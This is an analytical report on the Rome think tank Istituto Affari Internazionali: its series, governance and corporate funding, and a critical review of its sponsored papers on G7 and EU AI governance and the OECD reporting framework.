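# The Istituto Affari Internazionali's papers and commentaries on AI governance

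## The institute, its two series and its funding

The Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI) is a private, non-profit think tank in Rome that works on international politics. Altiero Spinelli, an Italian federalist who co-wrote the wartime Ventotene Manifesto for a united Europe, founded it in 1965 and became its first director. Its researchers cover European integration, defence, energy, Italian foreign policy and regions such as the Mediterranean and Asia. This work covers AI mostly as a matter of EU regulation, G7 diplomacy or defence technology. Much of the writing on AI appears in two series: the IAI Papers, which are longer studies, and the IAI Commentaries, which are short opinion pieces.

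### History, aims and leadership

According to the IAI, three Italian bodies backed the institute's creation: the Olivetti Foundation, the cultural association Il Mulino and the study centre Nord e Sud. The Ford Foundation also gave substantial support. Spinelli modelled the institute on British and North American think tanks and wanted a private body, separate from universities and ministries, that could still work with government. The IAI describes itself in much the same way today, as an independent institute whose regular partners include the European Commission, NATO, the Italian foreign and defence ministries, parliament and the Bank of Italy. Under Italian anti-corruption rules it counts as a private-law body under public control, which brings transparency duties, according to its compliance report for 2025, the *Relazione Annuale del Responsabile della prevenzione della corruzione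 e della trasparenza*. The institute's members, not the government, elect its president and director.

Under Article 1 of its *Statuto* (2024), IAI promotes knowledge of international politics in order to advance European integration, human rights, international security and sustainable growth through multilateral cooperation. An IAI author who recommends a stronger common EU line on technology is therefore supporting one of the institute's statutory aims. Agreement among several IAI authors on such a point is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected writers, though this is no reason to dismiss the argument.

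IAI is a mid-sized organisation with some 35 researchers and 17 support staff. Its *Relazione non finanziaria 2024*, a yearly report on staffing and training, lists 57 people under contract at the end of 2024, 25 of them aged 35 or younger. Only 22 people held permanent posts in 2025. The rest work as freelancers or on other non-permanent contracts, as is common where funding comes project by project.

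The institute's president is Michele Valensise, an ambassador and former secretary general of the Foreign Ministry, who succeeded another ambassador, Ferdinando Nelli Feroci, according to the news agency ANSA. The director runs the institute day to day, hires staff, manages the money and proposes the annual programme. Nathalie Tocci was director from 2017 to 2026. She also advised two heads of EU foreign policy, Federica Mogherini and Josep Borrell, and wrote the EU's Global Strategy, according to *Nathalie Tocci*, a profile by Bocconi University's policy institute, IEP@BU. A director may serve up to three consecutive three-year terms, and Tocci was in her third when the members chose a successor in December 2025.

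Marco Simoni succeeded Tocci as director on 4 May 2026. Simoni is a political economist at Luiss University in Rome who advised Prime Ministers Matteo Renzi and Paolo Gentiloni and then led Human Technopole, a life sciences research centre, through its first years. IAI's *Marco Simoni is the new Director of the Istituto Affari Internazionali* (2026) lists current work advising private companies in several fields, including AI, but does not name the companies. This is a relevant interest for the head of an institute that publishes on AI regulation, although the institute's 2024 and 2025 papers on AI governance predate the appointment. In June 2026 the board made Tocci chair of the Scientific Advisory Board, which gives a non-binding opinion on each year's programme (IAI, 2026).

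### The Papers, the Commentaries and their neighbours

The IAI runs several series side by side, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Series | Kind of text | Length | Language | Latest issue seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAI Papers | Studies from research projects | 3,500 to 6,000 words | English | No. 14 (September) |
| IAI Commentaries | Opinion pieces on current affairs | Up to 1,500 words | English, occasionally Italian | No. 51 (November) |
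| IAI Briefs | Short analyses from research projects | 1,500 to 3,500 words | English | No. 24 (June) |
| Documenti IAI | Studies and event reports | No word limit | Italian or English | No. 8 (October) |

Numbering restarts each year, so 25|01 is the first Paper of 2025, Federica Marconi's on AI governance after Italy's G7 presidency. Riccardo Alcaro edits the Papers, which were called IAI Working Papers before 2018. The IAI presents them as the product of its research projects, so a funder may have supported a given Paper, and it is worth reading the acknowledgements before the argument.

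IAI (2025) tells authors that its research staff will review and edit each Paper and that the series editor may refuse it. The guidelines don't mention outside referees. By contrast, the institute's academic journal, The International Spectator, sends each article to at least two independent experts, and authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Only the author's colleagues review a Paper, and although they may know the subject very well, they may also depend on the same funders.

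The Commentaries began in 2017, when the institute renewed its management and its publications. The IAI invites anyone to send a title and a short abstract to the editor, Lorenzo Biondi, and it publishes on a rolling basis. In 2024 it used the series to publish the winning entry of a student competition. Most Commentaries are three to five pages long. A Commentary is best read as a signed opinion that the IAI chose to publish, not necessarily as the product of a research project.

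The IAI Briefs, which had reached their fifth issue by November 2025, are published alongside the Commentaries, with their own serial number and count. New Commentaries were still coming out in November 2026. The Briefs are closer in content to the Papers, since the IAI reserves them for analyses from projects in which it takes part, and they seem to have taken over some of the Papers' role. The Papers reached at least number 38 in 2025 but only number 14 by September 2026, while the Briefs had reached number 24 by June. Consistent with this, Marconi, who wrote Paper 25|01, published a later piece on EU autonomy in the digital ecosystem as an IAI Brief.

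The Documenti IAI are a looser category. They go through the same internal review, but the institute sets no word limit and asks for no bibliography (IAI, 2025). Recent ones range from a five-page seminar report to defence studies of nearly thirty pages. Some of the institute's AI work appears here rather than in its two main series. IAI's *Pubblicazioni*, the running list of new titles, includes a 26-page study in Italian on AI and the Italian armed forces, published under Documenti in September 2026. Michele Nones, one of its three authors, is also a vice president of the institute and its anti-corruption officer.

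### Who pays

The IAI gets its funding from public grants, foundations, companies and membership fees. It lists its accounts separately from its non-financial report, which contains no income figures. Individual grants show who supports the institute, but not what share of its income each supporter provides.

The clearest amounts come from the Foreign Ministry. In its grant decree for the year, the Ministero degli Affari Esteri (2025) approved five IAI projects worth 100,000 euros in all:

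- 25,000 euros for a conference on the Western Balkans
- 25,000 euros for research on the United States, Italy and the Middle East
- 20,000 euros for a study of the Lobito railway and trade corridor in Africa
- 20,000 euros for work on European defence
- 10,000 euros for a study of Italian strategic communication

The IAI also shares a 50,000-euro grant with four other institutes for a project to bring Italian policymakers and foreign-policy experts together. The ministry had 739,100 euros to distribute that year, and the five projects received about 13.5 per cent of that. None of the five is about AI. A 15,000-euro grant for research on cybersecurity and AI went to a different organisation, Centro Studi Geopolitica.info.

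Italian law once allowed the foreign ministry to give research institutes standing contributions, and older descriptions such as Das Progressive Zentrum's *Istituto Affari Internazionali* still mention a "standing grant". The ministry now funds only research projects, according to Ministero degli Affari Esteri's *Provvedimenti attuativi dell'art. 23-bis del DPR n. 18 del 5 gennaio 1967*. The minister approves the priority themes after hearing the parliamentary committees, officials score the applications, and the money depends on the recipient carrying out the project and accounting for its costs. The institute therefore has less assured income than before, and the ministry has more say over the subjects it pays for.

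The IAI lists the European Commission, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Defence Agency as regular collaborators, without giving any amounts. The United States embassy paid for a 2024 project on Italy's 75 years in NATO, which included a simulation of the alliance's council for thirty young people.

The Compagnia di San Paolo, a large charitable foundation in Turin, is prominent among the foundations that support the institute. According to a report on the institute's 2016 activities from the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, the partnership dates from 2006 and covers research, conferences and publications. In 2024 the foundation also supported free course places for 26 students, a thesis prize and debates at six universities. Together with the CSF Foundation, it supports the IAI annual report on Italian foreign policy. Because this support is spread over many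 activities, it gives the foundation less obvious leverage over any one text than a project grant would.

Companies can fund the IAI by paying for a particular project, as Microsoft and Google have done, or by becoming members. Corporate membership has Silver, Gold and Platinum tiers, with benefits that include specialised advice and private meetings with international figures. The IAI's membership page does not list any companies, so readers cannot tell from it which defence or technology firms are members.

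Corporate members also have formal power. The statute divides them into three classes according to the support they give, and a member has three, five or ten votes in the assembly depending on its class. The institute had 254 individual members in 2024. If each has one vote, 26 companies in the top class could outvote them all. Corporate members may also propose candidates for the board, which approves the annual programme. But under the statute, a board member proposed this way must act solely in the institute's interest and holds no mandate from the company.

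The IAI tells prospective members that their support helps to preserve its independence, both financially and through the "exchange of ideas" and the choice of topics that interest business and public institutions. The financial claim is reasonable, since an institute with many funders can risk displeasing one of them. The rest is harder to accept, because companies that help to choose the topics have some influence on what the institute studies, even if nobody interferes with its conclusions.

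### The institute's rules for its own use of AI

The IAI's short, undated guidelines on its staff's use of AI, *Linee guida sull'uso responsabile dell'intelligenza artificiale*, apply to both researchers and support staff. They may use AI to assist their work but never to replace it, and they must keep control at every stage, from the first hypothesis to publication. They must understand the tools well enough to check the output, and guard against errors, bias, and breaches of privacy or copyright. Whoever uses a tool is fully responsible for the result. Staff must also follow the rules of a project's funders and take doubtful cases to the institute's data protection officer.

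The most demanding rule requires staff to disclose their use of AI and document in detail the tools, the data and prompts they entered, and the steps that led to the final text. They can do so in a statement at the foot of the work. The guidelines end with a sample statement, which is also their own disclosure. It states that ChatGPT helped to draft the guidelines under the author's responsibility and supervision, and that the author checked and adapted the contents.

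The note is candid, but it shows how far practice may fall short of the rule. It names the tool and its developer but doesn't include the prompts or identify the passages the tool produced. Readers of an IAI Paper with a similar note would learn that AI was used, but little about how much. The guidelines also set out no routine check or penalty. They address the institute's own people, while the September 2025 author instructions for Papers, which cover details such as footnote punctuation, have no rule on AI.

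### The AI Act, the G7 and the Hiroshima AI Process

The guidelines refer staff to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the EU's general law on AI and the background to most of what the institute publishes on digital policy. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. Makers of high-risk systems, for example in recruitment, credit scoring, policing or medical devices, must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. A third tier carries only transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is largely free of new obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, with stricter duties for the most powerful. The Act does not apply to systems used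 exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The G7 is an informal forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also takes part. The G7 cannot make binding law. Its presidency rotates every year, and the country that holds it largely sets the agenda. Italy held the presidency in 2024, when the IAI co-chaired Think7, the group of think tanks that advises the presidency.

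In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process to agree on common principles for the most advanced AI systems. That October they published guiding principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop such systems. The Code recommends eleven actions to developers, including testing their systems for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what the systems can and cannot do, protecting them against theft and, where feasible, marking AI-generated content. The Code is voluntary, and the G7 has no power to fine companies that don't follow it.

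## Two papers on the G7 and AI governance

Italy's G7 presidency led to two IAI Papers on AI. In *The G7 and AI Governance* (24|28, 2024), Francesca Maremonti asks how the G7 can make the voluntary Code of Conduct firmer and what it can offer non-members. In *AI Governance and Geopolitical Challenges* (25|01, 2025), Federica Marconi examines how the EU, the United States and China compete to spread their AI rules, and what the G7 can do about it. Microsoft and Google funded IAI projects on these subjects, so the two papers are a useful test of whether a sponsor's interests show in the institute's work.

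### The joint study of March 2024

Both authors had already written about the G7 with Ettore Greco, the IAI's executive vice president. Their joint study, *The Transformative Potential of AI and the Role of G7* (Documenti IAI 24|03), came out on 13 March 2024, a day before the G7's industry and digital ministers began a two-day meeting in Verona and Trento. In it, Greco, Marconi and Maremonti argue that incompatible national rules can work like trade barriers, because a company has to adapt the same AI product for each market. They want G7 governments to agree on definitions and on which uses count as high-risk. They also argue that rules should be easy to revise and that governments may only need to amend existing sector laws. To check whether the G7's principles have any effect, they call for regular reporting and peer review.

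The study leans towards business. Greco and colleagues cite a 2023 open letter that objected to the AI Act's compliance costs and liability risks, but they don't set out the case for the obligations that the companies disliked. They also mention surveys of business leaders who prefer narrowly targeted rules, without identifying the surveys. Some of their claims about AI products have no source, including one that teachers who use a tutoring system called CENTURY save six hours a week.

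### Maremonti on the Code of Conduct and Africa

Maremonti sees two problems. The first is fragmentation in how countries govern AI. The United States has favoured markets and voluntary commitments, the EU regulates by risk, China keeps innovation under state control, and India builds AI into public digital infrastructure. Countries new to AI governance copy one of these models, which spreads the differences further. The second problem is a digital divide between the countries that develop AI and the low- and middle-income countries that lack the infrastructure, skills and rules to use it.

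On fragmentation, Maremonti argues for the G7 on the grounds that its non-binding principles can still shape national law, citing President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Japan's updated guidance for companies and the EU's AI Act. Maremonti therefore treats the Code as a "temporary measure towards possibly more binding rules".

The evidence for this influence is second-hand. It comes from *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), a report by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Members of the European Parliament told them that the Code directly inspired parts of the AI Act. That is plausible for late additions, such as the rules on general-purpose models, but the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the Code existed. The Japanese government, which began the Hiroshima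 AI Process, also funded the CSIS report. The Code plausibly had some influence on the Act, but these interviews are weak evidence that the G7 can generally shape national law.

Maremonti warns that the process will stagnate if the G7 cannot turn its principles into practical measures. The G7 has no permanent staff, and each new presidency can drop what the last one started. Maremonti proposes working through bodies that do have staff, chiefly the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and UNESCO. They could design the monitoring and keep it going from one presidency to the next.

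Maremonti also suggests including AI stakeholders as observers in G7 working groups, arguing that companies know which safeguards are technically feasible because they build the systems. Many companies had published their own AI principles since 2016, but without common guidelines the results were patchy. Observers could help write workable tools for the Code and bring these scattered efforts together.

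Maremonti makes the proposal in one sentence, citing an article by EY, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. Maremonti counts civil society and academics among the relevant stakeholders but doesn't say who would choose the observers, how many seats each group would get or whether observers could see draft texts. Whether the idea is a good one depends on these details. Unlike large companies, small charities and university departments usually can't afford to send a specialist to every meeting. Without reserved seats or travel money, an open invitation would mostly bring in the companies that the Code is meant to guide.

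The Paper also slightly overstates how far the G7 had already gone. Citing CSIS, Maremonti writes that G7 leaders had committed to gathering developers' views through requests for comment, working groups and formal meetings. In the CSIS report, these are Allen and Adamson's own recommendations, and they attribute to the G7 only a more general commitment to increase stakeholder engagement.

The second half of the Paper is about Africa, where 63 per cent of people have no internet access. China has called the G7 an "elite club", and Maremonti thinks the G7 would invite that charge if it concerned itself only with its members' rules. The main response under Italy's presidency was the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy set up with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). It was to start with nine countries: Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Egypt, Kenya, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Ivory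 Coast and the Republic of Congo. One pilot programme would support start-ups with data, computing power and training, and another would develop models in local languages for fields such as farming, health and energy. Maremonti wants the G7 to follow through on the Hub and use it to extend its work on AI governance beyond its own members, in line with the African Union's continental AI strategy.

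This part is more concrete than the discussion of the Code, but it reads more like a description of the Hub's plans than a test of them. Maremonti gives no budget or measure of success. The Paper repeats an estimate, taken from an article about the Hub, that AI could add 2.9 trillion dollars to Africa's economy by 2030. Africa's annual output was roughly that size in 2024. Maremonti doesn't specify whether the estimate refers to yearly output, which would require the continent's economy to double in about six years, or to a total over several years, which would be less startling.

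### Marconi on three models of regulation

Marconi starts from the same fragmentation but treats it as a contest for influence. Whoever writes the rules that other countries adopt gains power over their markets, as the EU did when several countries followed its data protection law, the GDPR. Marconi compares the three main competitors' rules by their scope, who enforces them, and whether checks come before or after harm.

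| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One broad law on developing and using AI | Guidelines and laws for particular sectors | Separate rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI |
| Checks | Before harm, with duties that rise with the level of risk | After harm, with developers and providers answerable for risks that have materialised | Technical measures and safety guidelines to reduce risks, with no ranking by severity |
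| Enforcement | Central, through the European AI Office together with national authorities | Dispersed, with different policies for different applications | Binding national rules, with a general AI law possibly to follow |

The comparison is a useful introduction, but each government mixes checks before and after harm, and the models differ in emphasis. Marconi presents the United States as acting only after harm, but also reports that Biden's order led to reporting and safety-testing requirements for powerful models, which are advance checks. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also rely partly on advance checks, since they require a security assessment for many public services. In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities do most of the work on high-risk systems.

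According to Marconi, the three powers also try to win over the Global South in different ways. China offers AI systems tailored to a country's needs in security, health or education, which can leave the buyer dependent on Chinese suppliers. It promotes its regulatory ideas through the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme. Marconi expected the United States to rely on spending and research, and the EU to set a precedent through the AI Act, which applies to foreign companies that serve the European market.

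Many of the countries they are courting have had little say in international talks on AI and want more. Marconi also notes that India and others seem to prefer light regulation. This fits poorly with the prediction about the EU, because a country that wants light rules has a reason not to copy the AI Act, even if its exporters have to comply with it. The GDPR shows that EU law can spread, but Marconi doesn't explain why AI law would spread the same way.

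The Paper then presents a table of the results of Italy's presidency, which include a reporting framework for the Code, a toolkit on AI in the public sector, a compendium of digital government services, a survey of digital identity systems, an action plan on AI and work, a commitment on cross-border data flows, and the AI Hub. The OECD was involved in every entry except the Hub, which supports Maremonti's point that the G7 depends on outside staff. Most of these results are documents. The table reliably records what the presidency launched or published, but it does not show whether any government changed its practice.

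### Sources and forecasts

Neither author conducted interviews or collected new data. Both cite official declarations for what the G7 did, and those passages are the best supported. Elsewhere they rely on other think tanks, news articles and consultancies, and Marconi takes much of the legal detail from client notes by law firms such as Mintz, DLA Piper and Bird & Bird. This is normal for a short policy paper, but a reader who wants to use a particular claim should check the original source.

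The economic forecasts need the most caution. Maremonti's figure of 15.7 trillion dollars added to the world economy by 2030 comes from a 2017 study by the consultancy PwC, published five years before ChatGPT. Marconi cites an International Monetary Fund review for the forecast that North America and China will take about 70 per cent of the gains, with GDP rising by 14 per cent in North America and 26 per cent in China. Those numbers match the PwC study, so the two Papers offer only one independent estimate between them.

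Marconi also cites a forecast from Grand View Research, a seller of market reports, that the AI market will grow by 36.6 per cent a year from 2024 to 2030. At that rate, a market of 197 billion dollars in 2023 would reach about 1.7 trillion in 2030. Another estimate puts AI's contribution to annual productivity growth between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points. Little in either Paper depends on these numbers, since the case for monitoring the Code or for including African countries would be much the same if the gains were half as large.

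### What happened next

Marconi expected the incoming Trump administration to roll back Biden's policies on AI, an easy prediction since Trump had campaigned on it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and ten days after Marconi had last updated the Paper. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. Maremonti had used it as an example of the G7's influence on national policy, and Marconi still counted it in the conclusion as a sign of the growing importance of AI governance. National rules that a president can revoke alone are weak evidence of lasting convergence.

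The prediction about the EU is harder to judge. The AI Act applies to foreign companies, as Marconi wrote, but the Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, which makes it a less settled model for others to copy.

Maremonti's hopes for monitoring came partly true. In 2024 the G7 under Italy's presidency asked the OECD to find a way to track how companies apply the Code, and the OECD ran a pilot from July to September. It launched the full version in February 2025, after Italy's presidency had ended. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes questions built around the Code's eleven actions, which organisations answer in public reports on matters such as risk assessment and incidents.

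Participation has also grown. The OECD's public list has 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in both years. The host country seems to affect who reports. France held the presidency in 2026, and ten French organisations reported that year, after none in 2025. Italy's government helped to create the framework, but no Italian organisation appears in either year. The list has none from Britain, China or Africa either.

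The reports are a weak form of monitoring. The OECD does not review or verify them, and taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the Code. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, reviewers found the first reports vague, uneven in scope and hard to compare or check.

The OECD launched a second version in May 2026. The OECD (2026) promises simpler reporting for small firms and separate questions for those that build models, those that build applications and those that only use them. More than fifty organisations pledged to take part, although two of the best known, Mistral AI and Capgemini, had not reported by 19 November. The new version still has no questions about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. As *Unmitigated?* points out, a company could describe its whole risk management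 process without naming any risks.

Greco and colleagues asked for reporting and peer review in March 2024, and the G7 has so far delivered only the reporting. Maremonti called the OECD pilot a milestone towards enforceability, which was too hopeful. CSIS identified one way the G7's Code might have gained legal weight. The EU could have presumed that companies following a more detailed version of it also met the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. Instead, the EU drew up its own code, published in July 2025. The G7's Code remains voluntary three years after its adoption.

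Marconi's more recent writing is less optimistic than the 2025 Paper, which ended by calling progress on codes and principles a promising sign. In *From commitments to coordination* (2026), an article for a volume on the G7 summit in Évian, Marconi writes that since Canada's 2025 presidency the G7 has shifted its attention towards helping governments and small firms adopt AI, along with new work on quantum technology. France put more emphasis on security. Marconi judges that implementation is uneven and often falls short of what leaders promised, and that American engagement is highly uncertain. This is close to the stagnation Maremonti had warned about, with more activity around AI but little progress on common rules.

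### Microsoft, Google and the question of influence

Neither PDF includes the name of a funder. A note on the opening page of 25|01 gives the title of the project behind it, *AI Governance and Geopolitical Challenges under Italy's G7 Presidency*. On its page for that project, the IAI lists Google Italy as the funder and 25|01 as a publication.

Paper 24|28 doesn't mention a project either, but it almost certainly belongs to *The G7 and AI Governance* (2024), a project the IAI ran with funding from Microsoft. The Paper has the same main title as the project and the same themes of AI regulation, the monitoring of developers and the role of the Global South. Maremonti was one of the project's three researchers, with Greco and Marconi. The IAI lists no publications on the project page, but the programme for *The AI Roadmap of G7* (2024), an event it organised "in cooperation with Microsoft",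 includes Maremonti's presentation of the Paper on the day it was published. Microsoft's government affairs director for Italy sat on the panel.

Companies also funded other projects on the G7 and AI that year. Amazon Web Services paid for *The G7 Policy Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the same three researchers. They presented papers on competition and privacy around the time G7 competition and data protection authorities met. Comin & Partners, an Italian public affairs consultancy, funded *Digital Innovation and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which included a meeting between companies and G7 officials in Trento in March 2024. The institute was co-chairing Think7 at the time, so companies were paying for research at an organisation with an official role in advising the presidency. It isn't clear who, if anyone, funded the joint study of March 2024.

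The recommendations are in line with the sponsors' public commitments. The Trento meeting ended with a joint text, the *Dichiarazione di Trento sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*, which expresses a general commitment to closer cooperation and a secure, inclusive digital future. It lists Google and Microsoft as participants. In February 2025, both companies made a more specific pledge to report under the OECD framework, according to *OECD launched framework to monitor application* (2025), an entry in the database Digital Policy Alert. Aligned rules save money for companies that sell the same product in many countries, and observer seats would give them earlier access to G7 discussions. The Africa proposals also suit Microsoft, which has since joined Domyn, an Italian AI firm, in a collaboration with the AI Hub, according to the magazine Italian Traditions.

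Many people in the field held these views, which could innocently explain the fit. CSIS had already recommended OECD monitoring and more input from companies in the spring of 2024, because the G7 lacks permanent staff, the same reason Maremonti gives. CSIS credits only the Japanese government with supporting that report. *Advancing the G7's Relationship with Africa through AI*, also from CSIS, made a similar case for cooperation with African countries. Maremonti cites the first report repeatedly, so it is a more likely source for the Paper's main proposals than anything Microsoft asked for.

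But CSIS is not a fully independent comparison. Japan had its own reason to want the Hiroshima process to succeed, and Allen is listed with Google and Microsoft as a participant in the Trento declaration. The T7 (2024) communiqué, which called for more effective and inclusive governance of technology, does not help much either, because the IAI co-chaired the group that wrote it. Officials, companies and think tanks met throughout the year, and any view they share is partly a product of those meetings.

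The recommendations alone therefore don't establish whether the sponsors had any influence, but what the Papers omit is more telling. Both authors worry that the gains from AI will concentrate in a few countries, but neither discusses the concentration of power in a few companies, among them the two sponsors. Marconi does raise it in G7 France: The Évian Summit, warning that the G7's business and technology groups "tend to amplify the voices of major technology companies" and calling for participation beyond Big Tech. The same warning would have improved Maremonti's proposal for observers. The omission may have come from the sponsors, the authors' caution or the choice of subject, and the change by 2026 may reflect events as much as funding. The Évian article does show that an IAI researcher whose earlier work Google had funded was willing to criticise large technology companies in print.

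The failure to disclose is easier to establish, and one sentence in each IAI Paper could have prevented it by telling readers about Microsoft and Google before they weighed the advice. CSIS included a similar sentence at the end of its report, thanking the Japanese government.

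## EU digital policy and military AI in the two series

The IAI published 167 pieces in its two main series, Papers and Commentaries, from January 2024 to November 2026. Judging by their titles, five are mainly about AI, and none is mainly about the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus or military AI. IAI researchers wrote four of the five during or just after Italy's G7 presidency, for projects funded by Google, Amazon and, almost certainly, Microsoft. The fifth is by an outside author.

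### How many publications are about AI

The titles come from the IAI's online lists and from individual Papers. A text counts as about AI if its title names AI as the subject.

| Series and year | Titles counted | Highest issue number known | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2024 | 7 | 28 | 1 |
| Papers, 2025 | 34 | 38 | 2 |
| Papers, 2026 | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| Commentaries, 2024 | 40 | 79 | 2 |
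| Commentaries, 2025 | 38 | 61 | 0 |
| Commentaries, 2026 | 37 | 51 | 0 |

Judging by the issue numbers, at least 104 texts are missing from the count. The largest gaps are in 2024, which lacks 21 Papers and 39 Commentaries. If the missing texts cover AI as often as the counted ones, about three of them are on AI. The real number could be higher because Italy held the G7 presidency in 2024. Counting by title also misses any discussion of AI in texts on other subjects, such as IAI Commentary 24|22 on technological innovation and cybersecurity in the G7.

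AI appears in none of the 48 titles counted for 2026, but the institute covered the subject in other series that year. In February it published *AI 4 Italy: An Energy Policy Roadmap*, a seven-page paper by Pier Paolo Raimondi, as Brief 26|03. The study of AI and the Italian armed forces followed in September, among the Documenti.

### Greco on competition and privacy

Ettore Greco wrote the two Commentaries on AI, which cover competition and privacy. The IAI presented them in October 2024 with funding from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

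Greco (2024), in *Fostering AI Innovation and Competition* (24|57), discusses the concentration of power in a few companies, a topic the two G7 Papers leave out. The first concern is control of what developers need to build large models: training data, advanced chips, computing power, cloud services and skilled staff. A company that controls one of these can deny it to competitors. A start-up that rents computing power from a cloud company, for example, may depend on a firm that also sells its own AI models.

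The second concern is that large companies will strengthen their position by acquiring or partnering with small AI developers. Greco cites Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, who considered such deals generally good for competition because they give developers access to resources they lack. But she also warned that the deals could entrench a company's position, especially if they included exclusive rights.

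Regulators were becoming more assertive by then. The British competition authority had earlier planned to focus on flexible principles, but in April 2024 it hinted that it might use its powers over AI markets. In July the EU, American and British authorities jointly committed to act against unfair practices. The European Commission also intended to apply the Digital Markets Act, its law on the largest online platforms, to AI built into services such as search engines and operating systems.

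Greco welcomes this cooperation but advises caution because AI markets are young and hard to predict. Acting too early could stifle competition, so authorities should keep studying the market and talking to companies and other stakeholders. Voluntary codes, including the G7's Code of Conduct, may help encourage responsible behaviour.

Greco's argument for caution is weaker than the account of the risks. Greco gives no example of an early intervention that damaged competition, while regulators fear acting too late because they saw a few companies come to dominate earlier digital markets. The fact that AI markets are young can also be a reason to act. Greco quotes a June 2024 statement in which G7 leaders encouraged their competition authorities to prevent harm "at an early stage". The Code of Conduct would also do little to solve the problems the Commentary describes, since it does not deal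 with exclusive partnerships or access to chips.

Amazon had a direct interest in both concerns. It sells cloud services, and by the spring of 2024 it had invested four billion dollars in the AI developer Anthropic. Greco lists cloud services among the inputs that a dominant company could withhold, so the funding did not keep a subject awkward for Amazon out of the text. But the advice to study the market further and avoid premature intervention suits a company in Amazon's position. The same advice is common among competition economists and officials, and the funding does not show that Greco would otherwise have written something different.

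The Commentary does not mention Amazon. The IAI names the company on the project's web page, where it calls the text a "policy paper". Readers of the Commentary would have no reason to look there, especially since the institute presents the series as opinion pieces. Commentaries, like Papers, can therefore come from sponsored projects.

In the second Commentary, *Balancing Privacy and Innovation in AI Adoption across the G7* (24|58), Greco (2024) starts from the risks to individuals, arguing that AI threatens privacy in unprecedented ways and that governments should thoroughly review their data protection rules. According to an abstract from the Anna Lindh Foundation, a Euro-Mediterranean cultural body, Greco finds that existing rules often deal poorly with biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and people's loss of control over their data. Greco proposes flexible, proactive regulation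 that does not stifle innovation, with the G7 and the OECD in leading roles.

"Flexible" here can mean that authorities can update the rules quickly, which may protect people better as the technology changes, or that companies have more discretion, which may protect people less. According to the IAI programme, the panel that discussed the text included a member of the Italian data protection authority's board, the general manager of the technology trade association Anitec-Assinform and an OECD official. It had no speaker from a consumer or digital rights group, who might have raised this distinction.

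### Economic security more than safety and rights

Most of the work on technology in the two series is about economic security, meaning a country's ability to obtain what its economy needs and to keep rivals from acquiring sensitive companies and technologies. Four Papers are about semiconductors and three are about AI. Four other texts are about investment and takeover screening, in which a government reviews a deal and can block it or set conditions. Marconi wrote three of these, including Commentary 25|43 of July 2025, on the shift in EU investment screening from market protection to economic security.

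Maremonti's work moved in the same direction. After papers on transatlantic data governance (24|25) and the G7 (24|28), Maremonti wrote IAI Paper 25|10 on the regulatory side of de-risking, the EU's policy of reducing risky dependencies, above all on China, without cutting off trade. It came out in June 2025, the same month as IAI Papers on Italy's semiconductor industry (25|05) and critical raw materials (25|09). Maremonti's study of chip supply chains between the EU and Taiwan (26|05) followed in May 2026.

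This is a natural choice for a foreign-policy institute, and it matters for AI because the most capable models need large numbers of advanced chips. But secure supplies do not make an AI system safe or fair. A European bank's credit-scoring system could run on European chips in a European data centre and still discriminate against applicants. Greco's Commentary on privacy is the clearest exception to the pattern, since it starts from what AI can do to individuals.

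The one recent Paper on AI by an outside author also treats it mainly as a contest between countries. Hüsch (2025) wrote *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?* (25|22) for an EU-Japan symposium on economic security. The Paper judges countries by five factors:

- economic power and the strength of the private sector
- innovation and thought leadership
- adoption
- regulation and governance
- technology diplomacy

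The United States and China lead in economic scale and in infrastructure, which requires hundreds of billions in funding. Hüsch argues that smaller economies such as Japan can still lead in other ways, for instance by developing small, specialised models, using AI well or writing rules that balance innovation against risk.

This is a useful correction to rankings that consider only the largest models, and it gives middle-sized countries something practical to do. How far it helps them depends on whether strength in one area can offset weakness in another. A country with excellent rules and wide adoption may still rely on foreign companies for its models. Counting regulation as a form of leadership also changes how one judges it, since a rule that protects people well at home might earn a government little influence abroad if no other country copies it.

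This Paper is number 25|22. An earlier IAI list gives its number as 25|19 and includes a subtitle about Japan's prospects, but that number is now assigned to a study of the Red Sea.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act appears in the two series mainly as one model among several, as in Marconi's comparison of the EU, the United States and China. No title in the count is about how the Act works, how Italy should enforce it or whether the EU should amend it.

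The Digital Omnibus made that last question pressing. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 to make EU digital law simpler and cheaper to follow. Its main proposed change to the AI Act was to delay most duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, because the technical standards that help companies comply were late. The duties would start once standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission also proposed to extend some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and to give the European AI Office a larger role in supervising systems built on general-purpose models. Such changes need the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit.

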